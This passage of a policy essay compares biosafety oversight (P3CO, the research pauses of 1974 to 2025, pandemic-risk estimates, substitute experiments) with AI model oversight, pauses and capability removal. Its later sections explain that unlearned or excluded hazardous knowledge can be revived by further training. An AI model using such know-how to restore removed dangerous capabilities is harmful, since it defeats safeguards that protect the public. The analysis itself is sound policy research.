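Anthropic's draft reverses the burden of proof in P3CO. An NIH applicant had to show that the research was worth its risks, and uncertainty counted against the project, whereas under the draft it would count in favour of release. "Imminent" harm is particularly hard to show, because the harm from a model usually depends on what some unknown person later decides to do with it. Active Site's trial could not rule out either a large fall in novices' success or a more than doubling of it, and an official who took evidence like that to court would lose.

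Requiring the government to go to court has advantages. The government would have to state its reasons, and a judge with no stake in the matter would hear the company's reply. It would also be harder for an administration that disliked a developer's politics to take that developer's products off the market. Congress could keep the court requirement but lower the standard of evidence, for example by letting officials hold a model for a short fixed period on reasonable suspicion and requiring stronger evidence for a longer hold.

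Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must notify, test and report, whoever paid for the training, but does not need approval before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. This approach avoids a queue before each release, but some problems are found only when people are already using the model.

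### Four design lessons, applied to both

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) draws four lessons from decades of American research oversight. Rules should be easy to apply, so that similar cases get similar treatment. A neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons, should enforce them. Scientists should have a guaranteed timetable and a clear way to appeal. The rules should cover everyone, including people who take no government money. The paper offers these lessons for a proposed board that would control access to new pathogen data, graded by what an AI model could learn from it. No one has tried such a board, but the lessons are useful for judging existing reviews.

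| | P3CO, 2017 | US life-science policy, 2026 | US review of AI models, 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | Partly: public criteria, no standard for referral | No: broad definition | No: officials keep the framework secret | Partly: a compute threshold, then judgement |
| Neutral arbiter | No: same department as the main funder | Partly: named experts, but funders set up the body | No: executive branch alone | Partly: the Commission, with courts above it |
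| Deadline and appeal | Neither | 90-day target, no appeal | 30-day limit on early access, no published appeal | No review before release; courts can hear challenges |
| Private work | No | Reporting by institutions with federal money | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market |

Clear rules are easier to write for data than for experiments or models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that their board could specify the virus family, the properties measured and the amount of data. They cite "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that GAO criticised, as an example of wording to avoid. A rule as exact as theirs would have prevented the coronavirus team's argument with NIH over whether a weakened virus counted. But an exact rule doesn't cover what its drafters failed to foresee, as when the old list of 15 agents omitted horsepox. Regulators can partly address this by revising the rules often, as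 Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend, and by letting reviewers examine unusual cases that the rules don't cover.

Neutrality is a problem in both fields, and reviewers who are independent of the funder may still not be neutral. In testimony to Congress, Parker (2023) proposed studying how to set up independent oversight of biosafety and biosecurity. Senator Rand Paul went further with the Risky Research Review Act, under which a board chosen by the President would have to approve federally funded research that could make certain pathogens more dangerous. A Senate committee passed the bill with support from both parties in September 2024, and bills for independent review or a ban were before Congress again in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

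Three biosafety professionals objected in a blog post that the board could examine every federal life-science proposal and would be open to political pressure. One of the bill's supporters, the molecular biologist Bryce Nickels, told Undark that he saw it as effectively a ban on gain-of-function research and had candidates in mind for the board. A board of people who want to end a field is no more neutral than a board of its funders. In AI, the administration that reviews models also buys them and wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, so it has reasons to be too lenient as well as too harsh.

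A review deadline needs a rule for what happens when it is missed. Under the 2026 policy, a proposal still waiting on day 91 keeps waiting. Automatic approval might let something terrible past an overworked review body, while automatic refusal would let officials kill a project by ignoring it. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed timetable but do not settle this question. Late cases could go automatically to a second panel with its own short deadline. AI models already get automatic approval, at least on paper, because a developer that has offered access may release its model when the period ends. The Commerce Department's action shows that officials can still intervene, and no published rule limits when or for how long.

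Appeals matter most where reviewers see few cases, since they have little chance to discover their own mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the Environmental Protection Agency and the health department already let people appeal other decisions to independent tribunals, so the government has experience with the process. A tribunal could have asked why the committee counted the delay against the coronavirus team. It would have needed to rule within weeks, because another year's delay would have strengthened the committee's objection.

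AI oversight clearly does better than life-science oversight only in covering private work. Export controls and the AI Act cover companies that have never applied for a grant, whereas the American funding rules could not have applied to Tonix's experiment in Alberta. But neither the United States nor the EU can review a foreign developer's model before its weights are published unless the developer cooperates. Bloomfield and colleagues see the same weakness in their own plan, which they say can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

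## Pausing the work

Reviewers need rules to judge individual proposals. When scientists or officials doubt those rules, or have none, they sometimes pause a whole class of research while they write new ones. Four such pauses stand out in the life sciences, from a voluntary one in 1974 to the federal suspension that began in 2025. Each immediately delayed some useful experiments, so its value depends on what people did with the time and whether the work continued elsewhere.

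| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1 transmission, 2012 | US funding pause, 2014 | US suspension, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it? | 11 scientists on a national committee | 39 influenza researchers | The White House | The President |
| What did it cover? | Two types of experiment | Work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Work that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route | Seven outcomes in any infectious agent or toxin |
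| What did it wait for? | A better assessment of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Public discussion and government decisions | A study of risks and benefits, then a new policy | A new policy, then guidance and review bodies |
| How long should it have lasted? | Until the scientists knew more, with a meeting early in 1975 | 60 days | Less than a year | 120 days for the policy |
| What happened? | A conference ended most of it after seven months | The researchers ended it after a year | The P3CO framework ended it after 38 months | The policy took more than 14 months, and paused projects still had to wait |

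### Recombinant DNA and bird flu

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria genes for toxins or for new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The group worried because the usual laboratory bacterium belongs to a species that lives in the human gut, and an escaped strain might spread there. For a third type, which used ordinary animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully before starting. They admitted they had few data on the danger and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile research.

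According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested against the pause but all complied. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists also attending. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The participants kept a short list of experiments on hold, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They had also realised that they could build weakened bacteria that would struggle to live outside a laboratory. The guidelines NIH issued in July 1976 required some experiments to use strains of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive in the environment.

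Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, so the pause probably prevented little harm. It was still sensible given what people knew in 1974. The delay was short, the work resumed in a safer form, and laboratories had a common set of rules. NIH could enforce those rules by withholding grants, since it funded the vast majority of such projects.

The influenza researchers who stopped work in January 2012 had a vaguer aim. After two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to pause for 60 days. In their letter, quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they said governments and other organisations needed time to decide how to handle the benefits and problems of such research. There was no clear way to tell when those decisions were complete, and the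 pause lasted a year.

By October 2012, three of the researchers wanted to end the pause. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) pointed out that Dutch advisers had again approved the containment in Fouchier's laboratory, an enhanced version of the second-highest level. Canada's public health agency had decided that the same kind of virus required the highest level. In January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over, saying that some countries had met its aims and others nearly had.

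According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, told reporters that his work would have to wait for American guidelines, which were not yet ready, while Fouchier, in Rotterdam, expected to restart his work that NIH did not fund within weeks. American rules could delay the experiments NIH funded in Rotterdam, but not closely related ones in the same building that had other funding.

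Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a persistent critic of such research, called the decision premature because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. A *Nature* editorial also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, though it credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits. NIH had used the year to draft a procedure for reviewing H5N1 proposals, which the health department issued in February 2013. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes that procedure as the model for all later US policies on enhanced pandemic viruses. The pause therefore had a lasting effect on policy but did little to settle the argument about risk.

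### The funding pause of 2014

The argument resumed in the summer of 2014, when federal laboratories reported mishandled anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox virus and a mild bird flu culture contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the country's safest. The Cambridge Working Group, which Lipsitch had helped to bring together, urged scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the work objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was safe and essential, and that nobody could reliably weigh its benefits in advance because its results were often unexpected.

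In October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding and set fairly clear terms. It asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, to weigh the risks and benefits of the experiments and compare them with safer approaches. The pause would end once the government adopted a policy based on that advice. Officials allowed six months for the advice and three for the policy. In the meantime, an agency head could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

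NIH first identified 18 projects. It halted work under contract but could only ask scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014). Some early orders went too far. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said hers covered surveillance of circulating influenza, and Kanta Subbarao said the pause would stop work on a small-animal model of MERS during an outbreak (KBIA, 2014). NIH wrote to clarify that it had not meant to stop surveillance. By late December it had let some MERS and influenza studies resume (Root, 2014, *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*).

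Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that 21 projects had been paused and that 10 of them had eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. His total may differ from the original 18 partly because NIH was still deciding which experiments the pause covered when it gave the earlier number. An exemption did not prove that a project was harmless. The earliest exemptions that an NIH official described to the advisory board were for animal models of MERS and SARS, which scientists needed to test treatments.

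Other agencies decided for themselves whether the pause applied to them. In NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), an official from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explains that an internal board had cleared the agency's own projects, which concerned vaccines and drug resistance. The agriculture department decided that the pause did not cover its bird flu work because it used poultry and not mammals. Both judgements may have been right, but nobody outside the agencies had checked them.

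The advisory board was scheduled to deliver its recommendations in six months but took 19, and the government then took another 19 months, instead of three, to put a policy into effect. For the last 11 of those months, the remaining work was mostly administrative, because the White House had issued guidance in January 2017 and HHS acknowledged that adopting it would satisfy the conditions for ending the pause. The department adopted its P3CO framework on 19 December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Scientists whose projects were still on hold had to resubmit them, and *Discover* noted that some of the research was out of date by then.

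### The suspension of 2025

The executive order of May 2025 covered far more kinds of research than the 2014 pause. NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for work that fit the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In June it suspended existing projects in the United States and terminated those in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It also refused to consider exceptions, so a scientist with an urgent reason to continue had less chance to argue for one than in 2014.

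NIH identified about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better tuberculosis treatment, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards, 12 of which NIH had flagged for possible resistance to treatment. The group says most of the suspended studies used standard techniques to learn how the bacterium survives antibiotics, persists in the body or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The group wants the funding restored, but it also cites a Washington Post report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers had judged safe. NIH was considering suspending a further 172 awards.

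NIH defended the longer list in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It had asked staff to find every project that might fit the definition, and it said they should not have removed those they thought harmless. Stopping every doubtful project is a reasonable way to begin a short pause, but only if officials then decide which ones can resume. In 2014, NIH began releasing MERS projects after about two months. In 2025, it offered no similar route to release, and the new policy, due within 120 days, arrived after 441. Even then, NIH kept the paused projects waiting for guidance and review bodies.

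In July 2025, ASM led a joint letter warning that the suspensions made it harder to develop treatments and diagnostics, and noting that the affected research already underwent a good deal of review. A pause could still be justified, but the existing review weakens the case for stopping tuberculosis studies without first asking the reviewers what they had found.

### How often an accident might start a pandemic

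Much of the quarrel in 2014 was about arithmetic. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that ten American laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of infecting at least one worker. They assumed that each laboratory had about a 0.2% chance of an infection in any year, so the chance of at least one in 100 laboratory-years is

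1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, carried the calculation further. The 0.2% came from four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at US high-containment laboratories. They put the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak of a transmissible influenza virus at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying gives

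0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or between about one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years and one in 1,000. They thought such a pandemic could kill anywhere from 2 million to 1.4 billion people.

Virologists objected that these figures described the wrong laboratories. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, made an estimate for his own laboratory in Rotterdam, which had extra containment, staff vaccination, antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan. He concluded that his research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of between 3 million and 40 million.

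That gap comes mostly from how the risk was calculated, and very little from disagreement about how influenza behaves. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, including some that worked with quite different microbes. Fouchier lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution his laboratory took, which is valid if the precautions fail independently. To use invented numbers, if a cabinet, a vaccine, a drug and a quarantine each fail once in 100 times, and independently, all four will fail together once in 100 million. But a worker who does not notice an infection will neither take the drug nor enter quarantine. If those two precautions always fail together, the chance that all four fail rises to one in a million, a hundred times greater.

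The accidents of 2014 give some reason to worry that several safeguards could fail from a single cause. Staff who receive a culture labelled as mild bird flu will choose precautions for mild bird flu, and if it contains H5N1, several of the precautions they need may be missing at once. Lipsitch made a similar point in 2017, telling reporters that he worried more about human mistakes than about engineering. However, an average across all high-containment laboratories probably overstates the danger in one of the best. Of the two estimates, Fouchier's is harder to accept, because it is more than twice the age of the universe and no accident record could support it.

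The value of the 2014 pause depends largely on which estimate of pandemic risk is used. If the 11 projects that never received an exemption each represented one laboratory, the pause removed about 35 laboratory-years of work. By the critics' estimates, that avoided between a 0.35% and a 3.5% chance of a pandemic, which would justify a great deal of lost research. By Fouchier's estimate, it avoided a chance of about one in a billion. The critics' range is too high for this calculation, since many of the paused projects would not have made a pandemic influenza virus and some of the work was only postponed.

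The government had hoped that an outside study would settle the matter. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess risks and benefits, and separately commissioned an ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016). Gryphon's report of April 2016 compared altered viruses with natural ones. It did not try to calculate the absolute chance of a pandemic, because too little was known about how often people make mistakes in biological labs. The report helped the board conclude that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, but it could not show whether Lipsitch or Fouchier was closer to the truth. A system for reporting laboratory accidents, had it been started in 2014, would have helped more with that question than another round of estimates.

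The benefits were also hard to measure. Lipsitch told Undark about a mutation that crippled an influenza virus in the laboratory but later helped a related strain spread around the world. This suggested to him that laboratory findings could mislead the people who track influenza. Kawaoka answered that his experiments had already shown why countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine. The ethical analysis concluded that a few projects might be clearly necessary or clearly too dangerous, but most would fall in between.

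### Where the people and projects went

Collins's figures show how many projects NIH exempted, but not what happened to the other 11 or whether anyone did similar work abroad or with private money. The best available substitutes for this information are studies of scientists who lost federal funding for other reasons and virologists' own accounts.

Some of those accounts involve research that posed little danger. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins told Undark that the government paused all of his laboratory's work on seasonal influenza, although he had not proposed to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant stopped for a few months over a strain he considered low-risk. Neither man is a neutral judge of his own work, but officials later agreed that some of the halted influenza projects were low-risk.

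*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examined a funding limit with clearer boundaries. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use new lines with non-federal money. The study measured how often American and foreign scientists built on the field's main papers before and after the decision, and compared this with research the limit did not affect. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the recovery was strongest among scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators.

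Stem cell scientists with money and contacts found a way to continue their work within a few years. Pathogen researchers would probably find it harder. Many private donors and some states were eager to pay for stem cell research, which did not need a high-containment laboratory, whereas few donors want to be known for funding a more transmissible influenza virus. Fouchier's position in 2013 shows that a pathogen researcher who already has a suitable laboratory and a second funder can still continue quickly.

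*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examined major NIH grants that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and were eventually renewed. In more than a fifth of cases, the new money arrived over 30 days late. The study used tax, earnings and census records to compare staff in laboratories whose money was late with staff in similar laboratories whose money came on time. When the late grant was a laboratory's only one of its kind, the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or almost 40%. In laboratories with several such grants, that chance did not change.

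About half of the people who dropped out of American employment seem to have left the country. The dropouts were 90% less likely than before to publish in a given year. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers suffered most, while most faculty kept their jobs and continued to publish. Gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the harm happens early.

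These results can be used to estimate roughly how many people a pause would affect. If the 40 projects suspended in 2025 each employed five people, and their laboratories had no other major grant, a rise of 3 percentage points would mean that six more of the 200 people no longer worked in the United States, with perhaps three of them abroad. The number would be smaller if the laboratories had other grants, and larger if a suspension of uncertain length frightens people more than a late payment does. Most of those who leave also publish less, so a funding gap appears to destroy more research than it moves elsewhere. However, the study covered biomedical research generally, and losing two or three experts might affect a topic that only a dozen laboratories can handle.

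Pauses can also be informal. In 2023 the New York Times interviewed nearly two dozen virologists for an article republished by the NZ Herald, and heard of a general retreat from sensitive experiments. Troy Sutton, whose H7N9 proposal had gone to the P3CO committee, said that by February 2020 the committee was satisfied apart from a few clarifications. That summer an NIH official told him by telephone that the agency would not fund the ferret experiments, and mentioned the public controversy. Such a decision has no stated scope or end, so there are no conditions a scientist can meet to have it lifted.

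Some interviewees said such obstacles push research towards countries with weaker safety practices. The article's most concrete example is a slightly different case from 2023, in which the US Agency for International Development cancelled a $125 million project to collect animal viruses, before fieldwork had begun. Pablo Tsukayama, a microbiologist in Peru, had to dismiss four scientists and drop plans to buy safety cabinets and ventilation for his laboratories. The cancellation prevented some risky collecting, since people can catch new viruses in the field. But it also left foreign laboratories less safe for future work, which raised r, the relative danger of the work that continues elsewhere.

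### What made a pause useful

The damage a pause did to research depended mostly on its scope. In 1974, scientists named two types of experiment to pause and left the rest of molecular biology alone. The written terms of the 2014 pause were almost as narrow, and most of its avoidable damage came from orders that went beyond them. The 2025 definition covered ordinary tuberculosis research from the start.

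A pause also needs a question that someone can answer in the time allowed. At Asilomar, participants asked how to contain each type of experiment, and they could answer by designing safer bacteria and assigning levels of containment. It is much harder to decide whether the benefits are greater than the risks when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of millions. In 2014, the government could have asked Gryphon and the advisory board a narrower question, such as which of the 21 projects would create a virus more dangerous than any in nature. They might have answered within the original nine months, and NIH could then have let the other projects resume.

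Every pause with a fixed timetable overran. Letting all paused work restart automatically on a set date would be reckless, because an agency could miss the deadline through neglect. It would be better to make officials renew the pause for each project every few months, with written reasons. Harmless projects could then resume without any official action, while a dangerous one would stay on hold for as long as someone was willing to defend the decision. NIH's exemptions in 2014 achieved part of this, but the scientist had to start the process and prove urgency.

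Participation was widest in 1974, when several of the people best able to do the experiments joined the call for a pause. It was also wide in 2012, because the leaders of both H5N1 laboratories signed on. The federal pauses of 2014 and 2025 bound only people who took government money. When the 2014 pause ended, Lipsitch wanted the restrictions extended to private funders. He was right that restricted work could move to private funding, regardless of whether his estimates were correct.

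### Calls to pause AI

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

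No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models within a year, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was not then training GPT-5 but the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Governments became more active in the months that followed. The United States issued an executive order and Britain hosted an international summit, though the success of ChatGPT would probably have prompted some of this without the letter.

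Compared with the Berg letter, the 2023 letter had a definite length and a useful task, but its scope was loose because it gave no measure of "more powerful". Its main weakness was that most of the signatories were asking other people, who had investors and competitors, to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues were promising to delay their own experiments. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) went further and called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build such AI safely, but nobody has the job of deciding when those conditions have been met.

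If one developer stops while its rivals continue, the delay to the whole field cannot be longer than the developer's lead. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and pauses for six. Rivals reach the same capability four months later than the leader would have, and the leader is two months behind when it resumes. With a lead of ten months, the same pause would delay the capability by the full six months and leave the leader four months ahead. This assumes rivals advance at a constant speed. They might go faster if they hired the leader's staff and took its customers, or slower if they had been copying its methods.

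Opponents of a unilateral pause stress that a careful company may give up its influence for only a short delay. They add that computer chips would continue to improve during a pause, so developers might advance in one large jump when it ended. Supporters reply that even a short delay can be useful, and that a developer who stops first makes it easier for others to agree to pause. Both arguments depend on how far ahead the leading company is, which companies know better than the public. The same reasoning applies to a country, except that a government can bind all its developers at once, so only their lead over foreign developers matters. Governments can also count large data centres and advanced chips more easily than they can find small virology laboratories, which would help them check compliance with an international agreement.

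A narrower pause would disrupt less work and be easier to end. A company that found its strongest internal model hard to control could stop using it for a specified kind of work, such as running other AI systems without supervision, until outside testers confirmed a specific repair. Anthropic's former commitment to pause had a similar condition, but Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards were good enough. A rival could still overtake a company that paused this way, but the company would give up only one use of one model for a few weeks and could continue its other research.

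## Removing the hazardous part and keeping the rest

A pause stops useful work along with dangerous work. Overseers would seldom need one if scientists could get the same knowledge from a safer experiment, or if developers could remove a dangerous ability from a model without damaging its other abilities. Biologists have argued about substitute experiments since the H5N1 dispute, mostly without a direct test. AI researchers can test removal directly by training the same model with and without the hazardous material and comparing the results.

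### Substitutes for the H5N1 experiments

In their 2014 article, Lipsitch and Galvani estimated the risk of a laboratory accident and argued that safer research would do more to protect people from influenza. They started from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, which allows an experiment to endanger people only if its benefit is large enough and no safer method can provide it. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments hoped for better surveillance and vaccines.

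Lipsitch and Galvani listed other ways to reach those goals. Scientists can study single viral proteins or viruses that cannot multiply. They can compare strains that infect birds with strains that infect people, or model viral proteins on a computer. If they need a live virus in animals, they can alter a seasonal strain but keep the surface proteins to which most people already have some immunity. Lipsitch and Galvani also listed research that would make the original question less important, such as work on a vaccine against all influenza strains. In slides posted by NIH, Lipsitch gave several approaches his own rough scores for risk, cost, speed and how widely their results apply. He put the risk from viruses that cannot multiply at about zero and scored the disputed experiments poorly on all four criteria.

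Their scientific argument is that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so the same mutation can make one influenza strain more dangerous and leave another unchanged. When other researchers put mutations from the H5N1 experiments into a more recent natural strain, it did not gain the expected ability to attach to human cells. A list of dangerous mutations would therefore be an unreliable guide to wild viruses. Surveillance was also too slow to make good use of such a list. Between 2008 and 2013, an important American database received about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were over eight months old when they became public.

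Kawaoka and Fouchier, who led the two H5N1 laboratories, replied in CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies*. Kawaoka said that relying only on seasonal viruses and isolated proteins could be "highly misleading" because H5N1 multiplies much faster than seasonal influenza and infects different cells and organs. Seasonal viruses have also already adapted to people, so they cannot show how a bird virus adapts to mammals. Fouchier agreed that the substitute research was important, but thought it would never settle questions about transmission without experiments on infectious viruses.

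Lipsitch and Galvani had partly conceded this. They accepted in their article that a full understanding of transmission would eventually require intact viruses, and in their rejoinder, *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), that the substitutes might not answer exactly the same question. But they thought officials should consider whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health, rather than whether it could address the same scientific question, which was the test in the health department's rules for H5N1 research. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018), Evans similarly objected that the P3CO framework overlooked how different experiments can serve the same values.

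The choice of test largely decides the argument. The department's test is easy to pass because a scientist can usually phrase a question so that only one experiment will answer it. The public-health test is harder to pass because reviewers must weigh a ferret experiment against a universal vaccine. It is also harder to apply, because a committee that refuses a proposal has no power to spend the money on vaccines, and nobody can promise that a universal vaccine will work. The public-health test suits officials dividing up an influenza budget better than reviewers judging a single application.

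Later evidence mostly supports Lipsitch and Galvani on surveillance. *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* describes a hypothetical case in which scientists found the 2009 pandemic virus in pigs before it spread among people. They would have rated it low-risk by the genetic markers known at the time. The paper still considers an assessment with genetic data better than one without. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had yet to materialise. Kawaoka also claimed that his results justified keeping stocks of H5N1 vaccine, but the United States had already bought tens of millions of doses.

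Kawaoka was nevertheless right that some questions have no safe substitute, as Sutton found when he had to use a weakened strain of H7N9. Lipsitch himself allows a narrow exception. He told Undark that such experiments could be justifiable with a virus that already infects millions of people daily, for example to learn how it escapes the immune system. In that case, the laboratory adds less to a danger people already face. The coronavirus proposal that the P3CO committee refused seems close to his exception.

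### Gain and loss of function in the same study

Another way to separate benefit from hazard would be to restrict research that strengthens pathogens but not research that weakens them. Scientists weaken pathogens, which is called loss-of-function research, to make vaccines or find out what a gene does. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, Georgetown University, 2023) examined how often the two kinds of research occur together.

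They used dates and subject labels to narrow PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical papers and abstracts, to 159,227 candidates. They wrote 201 rules of thumb for recognising relevant research and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts documents. The classifier identified about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Specialists read a representative sample of 488 to see what the scientists had done.

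About 29% of the papers reported both gain and loss of function. Weakened pathogens appeared in nearly twice as many papers as strengthened ones. Vaccine development accounted for 24% of all the papers, and for 35% of those that reported only loss of function. Scientists use the same procedures and equipment for gain-of-function and loss-of-function work, so a rule against a technique would stop vaccine research too. A rule against gene editing would also miss much of the work that strengthens pathogens, because about a fifth of the papers used an older method that needs only basic equipment.

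Reviewers also cannot always sort experiments by their expected result. In one study that Schuerger and colleagues describe, scientists altered a fungus to learn why it resists drugs. Some of the new strains could not grow in mice, while others grew faster than the original.

The total of 7,000 is rough. The classifier found about 80% of the qualifying papers, and only 58% of the papers it picked out qualified. The findings about overlap are more reliable because they come from papers that people had read. But the study covered all pathogens, and about two thirds of the papers read concerned pathogens that need only moderate containment. The study shows that banning a technique, or one direction of change, would be a poor way to separate benefit from hazard, but it leaves open whether officials can single out a few dangerous organisms and traits, as the P3CO guidance was meant to do.

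### Exclusion, unlearning and refusal

AI developers have three main ways to limit a dangerous ability. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data (data exclusion), train a finished model to perform badly on a hazardous topic (unlearning), or train it to decline certain requests.

| Method | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data exclusion | Hazardous documents, and much of what a model would learn from them | Whatever the model can work out from other material or read in a request |
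| Unlearning | The model's ready use of a topic | Traces of the knowledge, which further training can often revive |
| Trained refusal | The habit of answering | The knowledge itself |

In unlearning, developers use examples of the unwanted topic and of ordinary material to adjust a model's weights until it does badly on that topic and as well as before on everything else. Chan and colleagues describe one such method that lowered a model's score on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, and largely preserved its general ability. They add that a low score does not prove the knowledge is gone. Further training has repeatedly brought it back, often with very little computation.

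Training a model to refuse changes it even less. A chatbot learns from examples and human ratings to turn down requests for help with a weapon, but it would need the same knowledge to explain how a vaccine works. Refusal training is useful when the provider hosts the model and can watch for misuse. It also allows finer distinctions, since a model can discuss a disease and still decline to help someone spread it.

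Most biological models cannot refuse in this sense. A protein model takes a string of letters that stand for a protein's building blocks and predicts missing letters or the effect of a change. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model has no representation of its user's intent. They also cite a test in which chatbots' refusals poorly predicted the risk of the protein sequences the chatbots produced. A provider can still block certain inputs on its own website. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the AlphaFold 3 server does this for some viral proteins. Developers who release a biological model's weights have mostly relied on data exclusion instead.

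*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) mentions a newer approach, in which developers confine a hazardous topic to a small set of weights during training. They can then delete those weights from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. If this works reliably in large models, it would preserve more of the benefit than excluding the topic from training, which leaves no one with a complete version.

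### Biological models without viruses

The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, removed viral proteins from the training data of its open version. As a result, ESM3 did worse on viral tasks but lost little of its ability to predict how mutations affect other proteins. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened Evo 2's modelling of human viruses and its predictions about them.

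Some of the ability came back when researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 human-infecting viruses. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and gained what Chan and colleagues call a modest ability to identify COVID-19 variants that escape immunity. Nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 without the exclusion for comparison, so the researchers could not tell what share of the lost ability had returned. With ESM3, testers reconstructed known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts despite the exclusion.

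Maiwald and colleagues solved the comparison problem by training their own models, with and without viruses. They used an older and smaller design, ESM-2, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, with a score of 1 for perfect agreement with laboratory measurements and 0 for none. From the smallest size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viruses and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without them. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

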